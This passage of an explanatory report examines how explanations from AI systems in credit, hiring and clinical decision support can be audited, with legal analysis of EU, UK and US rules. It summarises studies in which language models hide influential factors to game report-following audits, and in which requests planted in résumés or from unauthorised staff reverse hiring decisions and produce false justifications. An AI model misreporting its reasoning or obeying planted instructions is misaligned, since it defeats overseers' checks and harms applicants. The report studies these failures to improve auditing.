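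An auditor would presumably be suspicious of a blank report and could decide to check all such reports. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their convention for blank reports makes the incentive as stark as possible. But a model can also gain by hiding just one factor, in a report that would not look odd. Suppose an applicant's debt always affects the answer (influence 1) and the postcode affects it half the time (0.5). If the model reports both truthfully, a third of the checks fall on the postcode, and the expected score is −0.028. If it reports 1 for debt and 0 for the postcode, every check falls on debt, where the report is exactly right, and the score is a perfect 0.

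### Checks that ignore the report

The repair is to reserve a share α of the budget for checks that the report can't influence. With m factors and a budget of k checks, the chance of checking a factor becomes

α × k/m + (1 − α) × k × p/(sum of all the reported numbers)

The reserve is spread equally across all factors, so even one the model rates at 0 might be checked. In the example with two equal factors, the loss from silence is now α × 0.333, where α is the reserve's share of the budget, and the loss from truthful reporting is still 0.083. Truthful reporting therefore has the smaller loss once the reserve exceeds 25% of the budget. Ten trials per check reduce the noise and lower this threshold to about 9%. Zhang and colleagues recommend a small reserve because, at 10%, truthful reporting had a smaller loss than silence in almost all of their test cases. That result depends on their data,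 and a lender's factors could easily be noisier.

Their proof also compares truth only with complete silence, as they point out. In the debt and postcode example, a reserve of just over 4% makes truth better than silence, but making it better than hiding only the postcode takes about 18%. Even with a 20% reserve, the model does best by reporting about 0.45 for the postcode instead of the true 0.5. The exact truth is always the best report only if the auditor devotes the whole budget to fixed chances.

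A reserve spread evenly over many factors also checks each one rarely. Suppose the postcode influences the model's recommendation on 30 of the lender's 1,000 applications, the model always rates it at 0, and the auditor makes one check per application. With 24 factors and a 10% reserve, each affected application has a 1 in 240 chance of a check on its postcode. Even if such a check always exposes the effect, the auditor has only about a 12% chance of catching at least one of the 30. Putting the whole reserve on the postcode raises that to about 96%. Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting the reserve towards factors that are critical to safety or that models have under-reported before, which helps if the auditor already suspects a particular factor.

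Giving the model a bonus B for each reported factor that the auditor checks would stop it from leaving factors out, but would encourage it to pad the list. A factor with no influence incurs a penalty of p² when checked but now also receives B, so the model gains by reporting any rating p between 0 and √B. If B is 0.25, rating an irrelevant factor at 0.3 adds 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 to the model's score each time the auditor checks it. An applicant would then get a longer list of reasons, some of which had played no part in the refusal.

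### The tests on language models

Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 200 problems from each of four datasets. BBQ contains questions designed to reveal social bias, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems. HotpotQA contains questions about a set of ten paragraphs, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions based on a list of facts. None of the datasets involves lending or another regulated decision.

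They began with a program that calculated the best-paying report for each of 4,000 combinations of model and problem, using influences measured in three trials per factor. It treated the factors as follows:

| Audit rule | Reported truthfully | Hidden | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks follow the report | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Checks follow the report, plus a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Fixed chances | 100% | 0% | 0% |

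The 63.1% in the top row probably makes the report-following rule look better than it is. The same share of factors became inflated once there was a bonus, which suggests that most factors had no influence and that a program reporting zero for everything would get those right by default. A 10% reserve brought truthful reporting to about 98%, and the pattern was similar under two other scoring formulas. These results confirm the algebra, but they don't show that a language model would behave the same way.

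The researchers gave the real models a menu of reporting options, including telling the truth, staying silent and inflating everything. When the menu listed the expected reward beside each option, the models overwhelmingly chose silence under the report-following rule and truth under the fixed rule. But the prompt told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so they only had to find the largest number in a list.

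In another version, the models saw a description of the audit rule but not the rewards, so they had to work out the best option themselves. They chose the truth much less often than when they could see the rewards. The description of the report-following rule even said that the auditor would almost never check factors rated 0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models respond strongly to stated incentives but are much weaker at working them out unaided.

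Repeated games with feedback gave the theory some support. The models hid more influential factors when checks followed the report. In a 20-round version with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this difference appeared early and persisted. Here too, the prompt described the audit rule and told the models to maximise their reward, and the researchers treat the results as showing only the direction of the effect.

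So there is little evidence that today's models would game an audit on their own initiative. A lender may still want the reserve, because a model could game an audit without understanding the rule if its developer trained it on such scores, or if a vendor kept the highest-scoring of several models. The experiments didn't test either situation.

The models' reports were often inaccurate even when no reward was at stake. On Zhang and colleagues' rescaled score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is worst, the models averaged 0.965 on GSM8K, 0.783 on HotpotQA, 0.709 on BBQ and 0.458 on StrategyQA. A model that answered 0.5 for every factor without looking at the question could never score below 0.75, yet the averages on BBQ and StrategyQA were lower than that. Some of the error may come from the test, which compared answers by their exact wording after some tidying and so could count a reworded answer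 as a changed one. In one HotpotQA case, the model answered "Not provided in the text", and the test recorded a changed answer whichever of the ten paragraphs was altered.

One BBQ case shows what an auditor could miss. Helen did badly on the maths questions in an interview and John did well, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to say who was good at maths. Its answer changed when the researchers altered the candidates' gender, their qualifications or the framing of the question. It rated gender and qualifications at 0 and framing at 0.1, while giving 1.0 and 0.7 to two factors that had no effect. An auditor following this report would soon discover that the two high ratings were wrong, but would never check gender. (The dependence on gender need not be bias, since swapping the two people can change which of them did well.)

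These checks also miss joint effects. In the invented credit model, the late payment and the high card use would each have an influence of 0, so a report could omit both and still earn a perfect score.

### When the explainer chooses the explanation

In the audit game, the auditor decides what "influence" means, but lenders usually choose their own method of explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom makes explanations computed after the decision unsuitable wherever the two sides have opposed interests. A bank that refuses a loan would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the refusal. A company building a tool to detect skin cancer, by contrast, wants its explanations to help the doctors who use it.

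A conflict of interest wouldn't matter much if only one explanation were correct, because an auditor could compare the bank's version with it. Bordt and colleagues argue that complicated models have no unique true reason for a decision. Explanation methods measure different properties of the model, and nothing in the model determines which property is the reason. (The competing measures of faithfulness raised the same difficulty.) A bank can therefore pick the explanation that suits it without saying anything false, by making four choices that outsiders would find hard to fault:

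- **The method.** Bordt and colleagues applied several methods to one model's prediction of whether a person earned more than $50,000. SHAP gave a large share to age, while a method based on counterfactuals put most weight on capital gains.
- **The method's settings.** These include how to measure the distance between two applicants when looking for the smallest change that would bring approval.
- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
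- **The comparison group.** In a toy example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of with their own group moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to another.

Even a single method can leave many explanations to choose from. On the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random labels. Researchers have also deliberately built models that make harmful decisions but have harmless-looking attributions.

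Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This seems right for discrimination, since an examiner who can vary applicants' postcodes doesn't need the bank's explanation. But US lenders' letters to applicants must accurately describe the factors they considered, so somebody has to check the stated reasons as well as the decisions. Some explanations are also easier to disprove than others. If the bank says that £5,000 more income would have brought approval, an examiner can prove it wrong by running the model once.

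### Fixing the method and opening the model

If the problem is that the bank can choose which explanation to give, the best remedy is to make it commit to a procedure before it knows which applicants it will have to answer. The bank would fix the model, the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the rule for ranking candidate explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it isn't top-ranked under such a specification. The definition assumes that the specification is sound and that nobody adjusted it after seeing the results.

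An applicant would still need to know that the bank had kept to its choice, but banks don't want to publish their models. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a cryptographic solution. The bank publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each explanation, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation from the committed model by the agreed method. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

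ExpProof's explanations come from LIME, a method that randomly varies the applicant's file and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs. A bank could rerun LIME until it got an explanation it liked, so the applicant supplies part of the random number that generates the variations. For neural networks with only two layers of 16 units, standard LIME proofs took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. These times are a poor guide to how long proofs would take for a language model.

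Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't help if the bank built the committed model to give innocuous explanations. A bank could also pick a convenient model without tampering, because many models may be equally accurate. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes a provider that trains many plausible models and keeps one that gives the answer it wants for a particular person. Requiring the bank to commit to a model before that person applies would make this harder, but the bank could still choose a model for the explanations it tends to give. An auditor would need to see the models the bank rejected to investigate that.

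Auditors need access to the model, even if they can pool the explanations that customers receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers auditors who see only decisions and explanations for a sample of people. Methods such as LIME describe the model's behaviour in a small region around one applicant, so the auditor needs other people in the same region to test the description. If the region covers one applicant in 100,000, a pool of 10,000 customers will usually contain nobody else from it. When the model uses many features, the regions can be far smaller, and the auditor would need an impractically large number of customers. The paper's proof doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define such a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only solution is an outside auditor with more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training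 data.

An auditor may learn little about a complex model from an explanation, even one computed honestly. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it leaves the reader with a less complex set of possible models than before. They prove that SHAP fails this test for decision trees in general, though it passes for shallow trees. Counterfactual explanations fail for smooth models in general, but pass if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. They recommend that developers disclose such limits, or state the region over which an explanation holds.

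This is a demanding standard. If a bank truthfully says that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval, the statement can still be uninformative in this sense, because the model might refuse someone with £46,000. The statement would be useful to an applicant who reaches exactly £45,000 with everything else unchanged, but not to an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats other applicants.

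In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) give the most direct evidence that explanations can work between opposed parties, provided the reader decides what the explanations cover. They simulated a lender that built a credit score from more than 500 features, using data on over 200,000 borrowers, and a regulator that wanted smaller differences between groups. The regulator saw only a summary of the score based on a few variables, and could restrict the lender to scores whose summaries looked acceptable.

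Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A summary of the score's average behaviour cut the gap to 0.9 points, and one that focused on variables related to group differences cut it almost to zero. Forcing the lender to use a very simple, fully transparent model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. The regulator in this simulation knew which problem it was looking for and could choose variables to match. If nobody suspects the postcode, a summary might omit it, and only checks spread over all the factors would have a chance of detecting its influence.

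## European rights to an explanation and to human oversight

In the EU, what an applicant can learn about a refusal depends on how much a person was involved in the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives special rights to people affected by decisions that a machine made alone. The EU AI Act of 2024, which applies only in part so far, also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system, and it sets rules for how those people oversee the system. US lenders must give refused applicants their reasons whether a person or a machine made the decision.

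Article 22 of the GDPR bars decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

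The word "solely" looks like a loophole, because a bank could have an officer approve every refusal its software proposes and then argue that the decisions were not solely automated.

### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, narrowed the loophole when it ruled on a dispute about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed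 to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender takes the last step. Article 22 requires a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and nobody disputed that the credit agency, SCHUFA, had calculated the score automatically. The Court found that the score had a "determining role" in the effect on the applicant, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

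The CJEU was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, while the bank might owe an explanation but generally wouldn't have the information to give one. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how it calculated the score. It also makes the calculation unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, whether or not the applicant objects.

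The judgment clearly matters for agents' recommendations, but it doesn't settle how the law treats them. Suppose a bank's agent advises refusing 200 loan applications a month, and loan officers refuse 198 of them. The officers have the final say on every application, yet the advice arguably plays a determining role. The bank could reply that the SCHUFA case involved two companies, and that no gap in protection arises when one bank runs the agent, makes the decision and holds all the information. That reply addresses the Court's concern about the gap, but not its point about the score's effect on applicants.

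The bank could also argue that its officers agree with the agent because the agent is usually right. The Court did not need to consider this, since it looked at what followed from a low score, not how carefully bank staff read the file. It also gave no threshold more precise than "almost all cases". An auditor can at least calculate the agreement rate from the bank's records, but should include only proposed refusals, because many easy approvals would distort the overall figure.

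### What the explanation must contain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency claimed a trade secret and refused to add to what it had already told her, which was that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

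An Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that this was insufficient. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so, saying the agency had met its obligation, though the agency had provided nothing further. CK sued again. The score the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, whereas the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

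The CJEU held that people in her position have a genuine right to an explanation, because they can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how. The firm must explain the system even if it is complicated. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step isn't sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to state how far different personal data would have changed the result.

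The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, much like the US rule that reasons must describe the factors a lender actually considered. The rest of the test requires that an ordinary person can follow the explanation. An agent's full log would fail that part, however accurate. A plausible account of equal weighting would be unfaithful if the assessment had worked differently.

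The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which is easy to check but lets the bank choose which variations to mention. A bank that varied one item at a time would also miss joint effects. In the invented three-factor credit model, it could truthfully tell the applicant that a longer job history would have brought approval, without mentioning that removing both the late payment and the high card use would have done so too.

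### Who checks that the explanation is true

The court in Vienna wanted CK to be able to verify what the agency told her. Otherwise, it reasoned, any firm could supply false information and the right would be useless. The court-appointed expert listed the minimum CK would need: her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check whether the rule she had been given was the one the agency used.

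The CJEU didn't adopt this list, and its ruling that a formula is not an adequate explanation weighs against it. It held that CK could use her general right of access to check her personal data and to obtain the credit profile that the operator had relied on. If there were two different results, the agency also had to explain the difference between them. But the Court didn't recognise a general right to whatever material a person would need to test the explanation. Without that right, a clever applicant might still notice a contradiction as glaring as CK's, but someone who received a coherent, false explanation would have nothing to compare it with.

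A public authority may be better placed to check an explanation. When a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that a trade secret normally overrides the right of access was incompatible with this requirement because it fixed the outcome in advance. The procedure gives the authority something close to white-box access in disputed cases. An authority that held the formula and a year of scores could run the expert's comparison itself. However, the Court requires the disclosure so that the interests can be weighed, and it did not tell the authority to audit the explanation as well.

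### What the AI Act asks of the overseer

Both judgments concern automated decisions. If a bank's officers actually make the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the right to an explanation that CK relied on is not guaranteed. Better human review could therefore weaken an applicant's claim to an explanation under the GDPR. The AI Act partly fills this gap, because its rules for high-risk systems cover recommendations as well as automatic decisions. Annex III of the Act lists screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk uses, but not detecting financial fraud.

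Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. To the extent appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
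- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer (the bank or employer using the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

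The wording on automation bias is weak. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a warning banner might meet that requirement without changing how often officers accept bad advice. The two articles are stronger together, because an officer who needs a manager's permission to overrule the agent lacks authority, and one with 90 seconds per file arguably lacks support. An auditor can check for both problems by looking at job descriptions and workloads. Neither article sets a minimum share of bad recommendations that the overseer must catch. Experiments with professional reviewers are a better guide to how many they catch than training certificates are.

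Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation from a deployer that based a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers almost all Annex III uses, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

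This differs from what CK could demand. The "main elements of the decision" should include things the officer added, such as a worrying bank statement. But the system's role may be hard to describe honestly. A bank could write that its agent "advises" and its officers decide, which would be formally true even if the officers had refused 198 of the last 200 applicants the agent advised them to refuse. The applicant would learn much more from the agreement rate, but Article 86 does not specifically require the bank to disclose it.

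### What applies now, and what the EU postponed

The GDPR rights apply today. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act would have applied from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on July 24. According to the National Law Review, the regulation entered into force on July 27 and postpones the duties for uses including credit assessment and employment. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI covered by EU product legislation.

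It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amended Article 113, which fixes the timetable, keeps August 2, 2026 as the general starting date and postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 14 and 26 are in those sections, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation already applies. But that right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, which doesn't yet apply to credit scoring or hiring. A bank would probably argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027. An applicant who wants an explanation this year has a safer case under the GDPR if the decision was automated.

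The amendment exempts Article 6(5) from the delay. That article requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on classification, with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. A provider that follows the official technical standards is presumed to comply. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 partly because these standards were late. Until auditors have a standard for oversight, they will have to work out for themselves what it means for a person to be "able" to interpret an output.

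The same package of proposals would also amend the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, EU lawmakers split off the AI part and passed it quickly, while the GDPR amendments remained under negotiation. The law the CJEU interpreted in both cases may therefore change before the AI Act's oversight duties take effect.

### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22, the rule on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These generally allow significant automated decisions but keep tighter limits for sensitive information such as health data. As safeguards, a firm must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

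In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The UK test therefore focuses more on what the human reviewer did, whereas the CJEU in the SCHUFA case focused on how the score affected the applicant. If a loan officer approved 200 of an AI agent's recommended refusals in an hour, the review would be hard to defend under either approach. If the officer read each file carefully and still agreed with the agent in 198 of 200 cases, the review would be easier to defend under UK law than under EU law, although no court has ruled on exactly this situation.

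The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates UK financial firms, including lenders. Its rules don't directly address how to explain AI, as its researchers point out in their report on a 2025 experiment. But its Consumer Duty requires firms to equip customers to make properly informed decisions and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications lead to good outcomes.

### Can people with an explanation spot a bad decision?

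The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, states that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues' *Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports an FCA experiment that tested whether explanations have that effect, using 8,860 UK adults recruited online. Each participant saw five hypothetical loan applications, imagined being the applicant, and chose whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision. Participants knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

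The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Data-centric:** every input available to the algorithm, whether or not it considered them, with the source of each and the average for past applicants.
- **Features-based:** only the inputs the algorithm considered, with the importance of each and whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- **Combination:** the considered inputs with all of those details.
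- **Combination plus rule:** the same, with the exact thresholds that determined the result.

Two of the five decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals. One refusal was based on wrong data. The explanation showed that a debt collector had opened an account against the applicant, but the applicant's profile showed that this had never happened. The other two refusals were due to faulty logic. The algorithm refused one applicant solely because of debt collection accounts, without considering that the applicant had an income of £180,000 and was using only 11% of the available credit. It refused another without considering an income of £280,000.

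The table shows the share of correct judgments with the data-centric explanation, and the change in percentage points with each of the others:

| Decision | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one factor alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
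| Refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

An explanation of what the algorithm considered made people slightly better at spotting the false data but markedly worse at spotting bad logic. If 1,000 applicants received a refusal like the one that ignored the £280,000 income, about 510 would challenge it after seeing the plain list of data, but only about 310 after seeing the full rule.

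Belton and colleagues suggest that a false entry may be easier to find in the features-based explanation because its list is shorter, leaving out inputs the algorithm hadn't considered. They add that this advantage could disappear with an algorithm that considers more inputs. When the logic was bad, they suspect that people who saw how the algorithm worked checked whether it had followed its own logic instead of whether that logic was any good. In the refusal over debt collection accounts, the algorithm had followed its rule perfectly.

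The evidence for the second hypothesis is better because the researchers could isolate the effect of the rule. Adding the rule to the combined explanation reduced correct judgments from 71% to 59% when the algorithm relied on one factor and from 36% to 31% when it left out relevant factors. It did not affect correct decisions. The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the data-centric explanation differed from the others in several ways. It was the only one to list inputs that the algorithm did not use, and this alone may have reminded people to ask about them.

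There is also some doubt about what counts as a mistake. Anyone could verify that the debt record was false, but the two logic errors were errors according to a simplified model the researchers built to predict missed payments. Some participants may have thought a lender is entitled to reject people with recent debt collections, whatever they earn. Seeing the rule may have persuaded them that it was the lender's policy, which is not quite the same as failing to notice a flaw.

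People were least confident with the explanation that helped them most overall. With this data-centric version, 72% felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision, and 62% found the information sufficient. With the other three explanations, confidence was 4 to 6 points higher and perceived sufficiency was 12 to 16 points higher. About 84% of people could also name the most important input, compared with 67% for the data-centric version. A bank that chose an explanation by asking customers whether they liked and understood it would therefore pick one of these three, even though they made people worse at catching bad decisions.

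Everyone in the experiment received an explanation, so the results don't show that explaining is worse than saying nothing. The participants were also judging strangers' finances for small payments, and someone with a real refusal letter might try harder. Still, the features-based explanation is close to what the CJEU described in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which was the criteria the firm relied on and the reasoning behind the decision. The experiment didn't test the Court's other suggestion, a statement of which changes would have altered the result. Such a statement may share the weakness of the rule, because it also presents the lender's threshold as given. For example, an applicant who learns that two fewer debt collections would have brought approval may never ask why the bank ignored a salary of £180,000.

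### A hiring audit that compared assessments with résumés

Some of these checks don't have to depend on the applicant. Hiring is another high-risk use under the AI Act, and *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared what language models reported about candidates with what the résumés contained. For each of 14 job descriptions from India in IT, law, medicine, hospital management and education, GPT-5.6 wrote a résumé that met only the requirements. The researchers then removed evidence of one, two or three required qualifications, or added one, two or three preferred ones, in every combination, which gave 15 versions per job and 210 in all. They gave each version 20 times to four open models.

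Because the researchers made the edits, they knew which qualifications each résumé supported. Human experts agreed with them about which version was stronger in roughly 80% of 186 judgments, so the yardstick is decent but not perfect. The next table shows in how many of the 14 jobs the models responded to the loss of three required qualifications:

| Model | Shortlisted the candidate less often | Gave a lower average score out of 100 |
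|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 14 |

The scores nearly always fell, but two of the models usually kept shortlisting candidates at the same rate. When the researchers asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, all four reliably detected the additions, but their detection rates for the missing requirements ranged from 87% for DeepSeek to 26% for MiniMax. A recruiter who relied on MiniMax's checklist would often miss that a required qualification was absent, though the résumé would show it.

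Roy and colleagues also tested whether outside pressure could corrupt the assessments. Some requests to change a decision came from staff without the authority to make them, and others were hidden in the résumés. Clear rules about permissions and clear separation of the résumé from the instructions made the models less likely to comply, though the effect varied by model. The researchers then compared the decisions, the stated reasons and the evidence in the résumé across 2,191 pairs of results, one with such a request and one without, in which the model's original decision was not the one requested.

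The attempts reversed 93 decisions, and all 93 had a new problem in the justification. In one, a model changed a rejection to a shortlisting and its verdict on the requirements from "not met" to "met", although the résumé was the same. The 100% rate is less striking because the model was supposed to shortlist only candidates who met every requirement, so if it shortlisted one who didn't, it had to either misdescribe the résumé or contradict its own reasons. The unchanged decisions are more informative. New problems appeared in 8 of 2,098 (0.4%), and an auditor who looked only for altered decisions would have missed them. Neither figure includes faults that were present without pressure, such as MiniMax's failure to notice missing qualifications.

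When a manager authorises an exception to a requirement, Roy and colleagues want systems to record the waiver separately from a finding that the candidate meets the requirement. Either can lead to the candidate being shortlisted, but a reviewer who sees only "requirement satisfied" can't tell whether the candidate had the qualification, a manager made an exception or the model made a mistake. Separate records would also help with Article 86, since an authorised exception is surely one of the main elements of a decision.

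The researchers acknowledge that they tested whether a stated assessment matched the résumé (consistency), not whether it reflected how the model reached its decision (faithfulness). In another part of the study, Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. An assessment that accurately listed the surgeon's qualifications would have passed the consistency check in both cases without mentioning the name.

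Reasons can also be accurate but make no difference to the decision. MiniMax shortlisted every version of the résumé for a backend software engineer in every run, including the version without evidence of database skills, automated testing or experience with programming interfaces. If it had written that it shortlisted the original candidate for those three skills, a recruiter would have found all three on the résumé, but a counterfactual test would have shown that the candidate would have been shortlisted without them.

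## Clinical decision support: whether the stated basis is the real one

In US medicine, whether a regulator examines software can depend on how well the software explains its recommendations. Software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may then have to clear or approve it before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software, provided that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. A language model can write a convincing basis for almost any recommendation, so this condition is a safeguard for such models only if clinicians can detect bad recommendations by reviewing what the models write.

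### The four criteria and the 2026 guidance

The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that isn't legally binding. To be exempt, software must meet all four of the Act's criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
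3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary of the changes by the law firm Cooley. Under the new version, a program that issues a specific directive still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program otherwise qualifies. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Without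 a list of alternatives, the doctor has to trust that the software was right to rule them out, or work through them unaided.

The FDA also moved its limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to review the basis for a recommendation. The version published on January 6 still mentioned urgency under the third criterion, as the National Law Review noted, and the FDA removed that wording on January 29. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the change makes little practical difference, and the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". In the agency's examples, it would not enforce the rules against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the same program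 predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

The FDA is concerned about urgent decisions partly because of automation bias, which it thinks is worse when people have no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that physicians routinely make urgent decisions, and that the FDA's only citation is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Later experiments in which wrong advice misled physicians are better evidence for the concern.

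To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the medical information it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it and how good it has to be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data, and the results of clinical studies;
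- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The guidance adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a practice guideline. Developers can use other approaches, and some may need to run usability tests. A usability test can show that clinicians understand an explanation, but a plausible explanation would pass whether or not it was faithful to how the software reached its recommendation. The FDA does not ask for a counterfactual test.

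### Two drug lists on opposite sides of the line

Two of the FDA's examples show how much depends on disclosure. Both programs search a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and produce a ranked list of authorised treatments. One covers chemotherapy and is exempt, while the other covers depression and is a device:

| What the clinician gets | Chemotherapy list (exempt) | Depression list (device) |
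|---|---|---|
| Clear statement of the inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Enough time to assess the studies | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
| The studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings and contraindications from the labelling | Yes | No |

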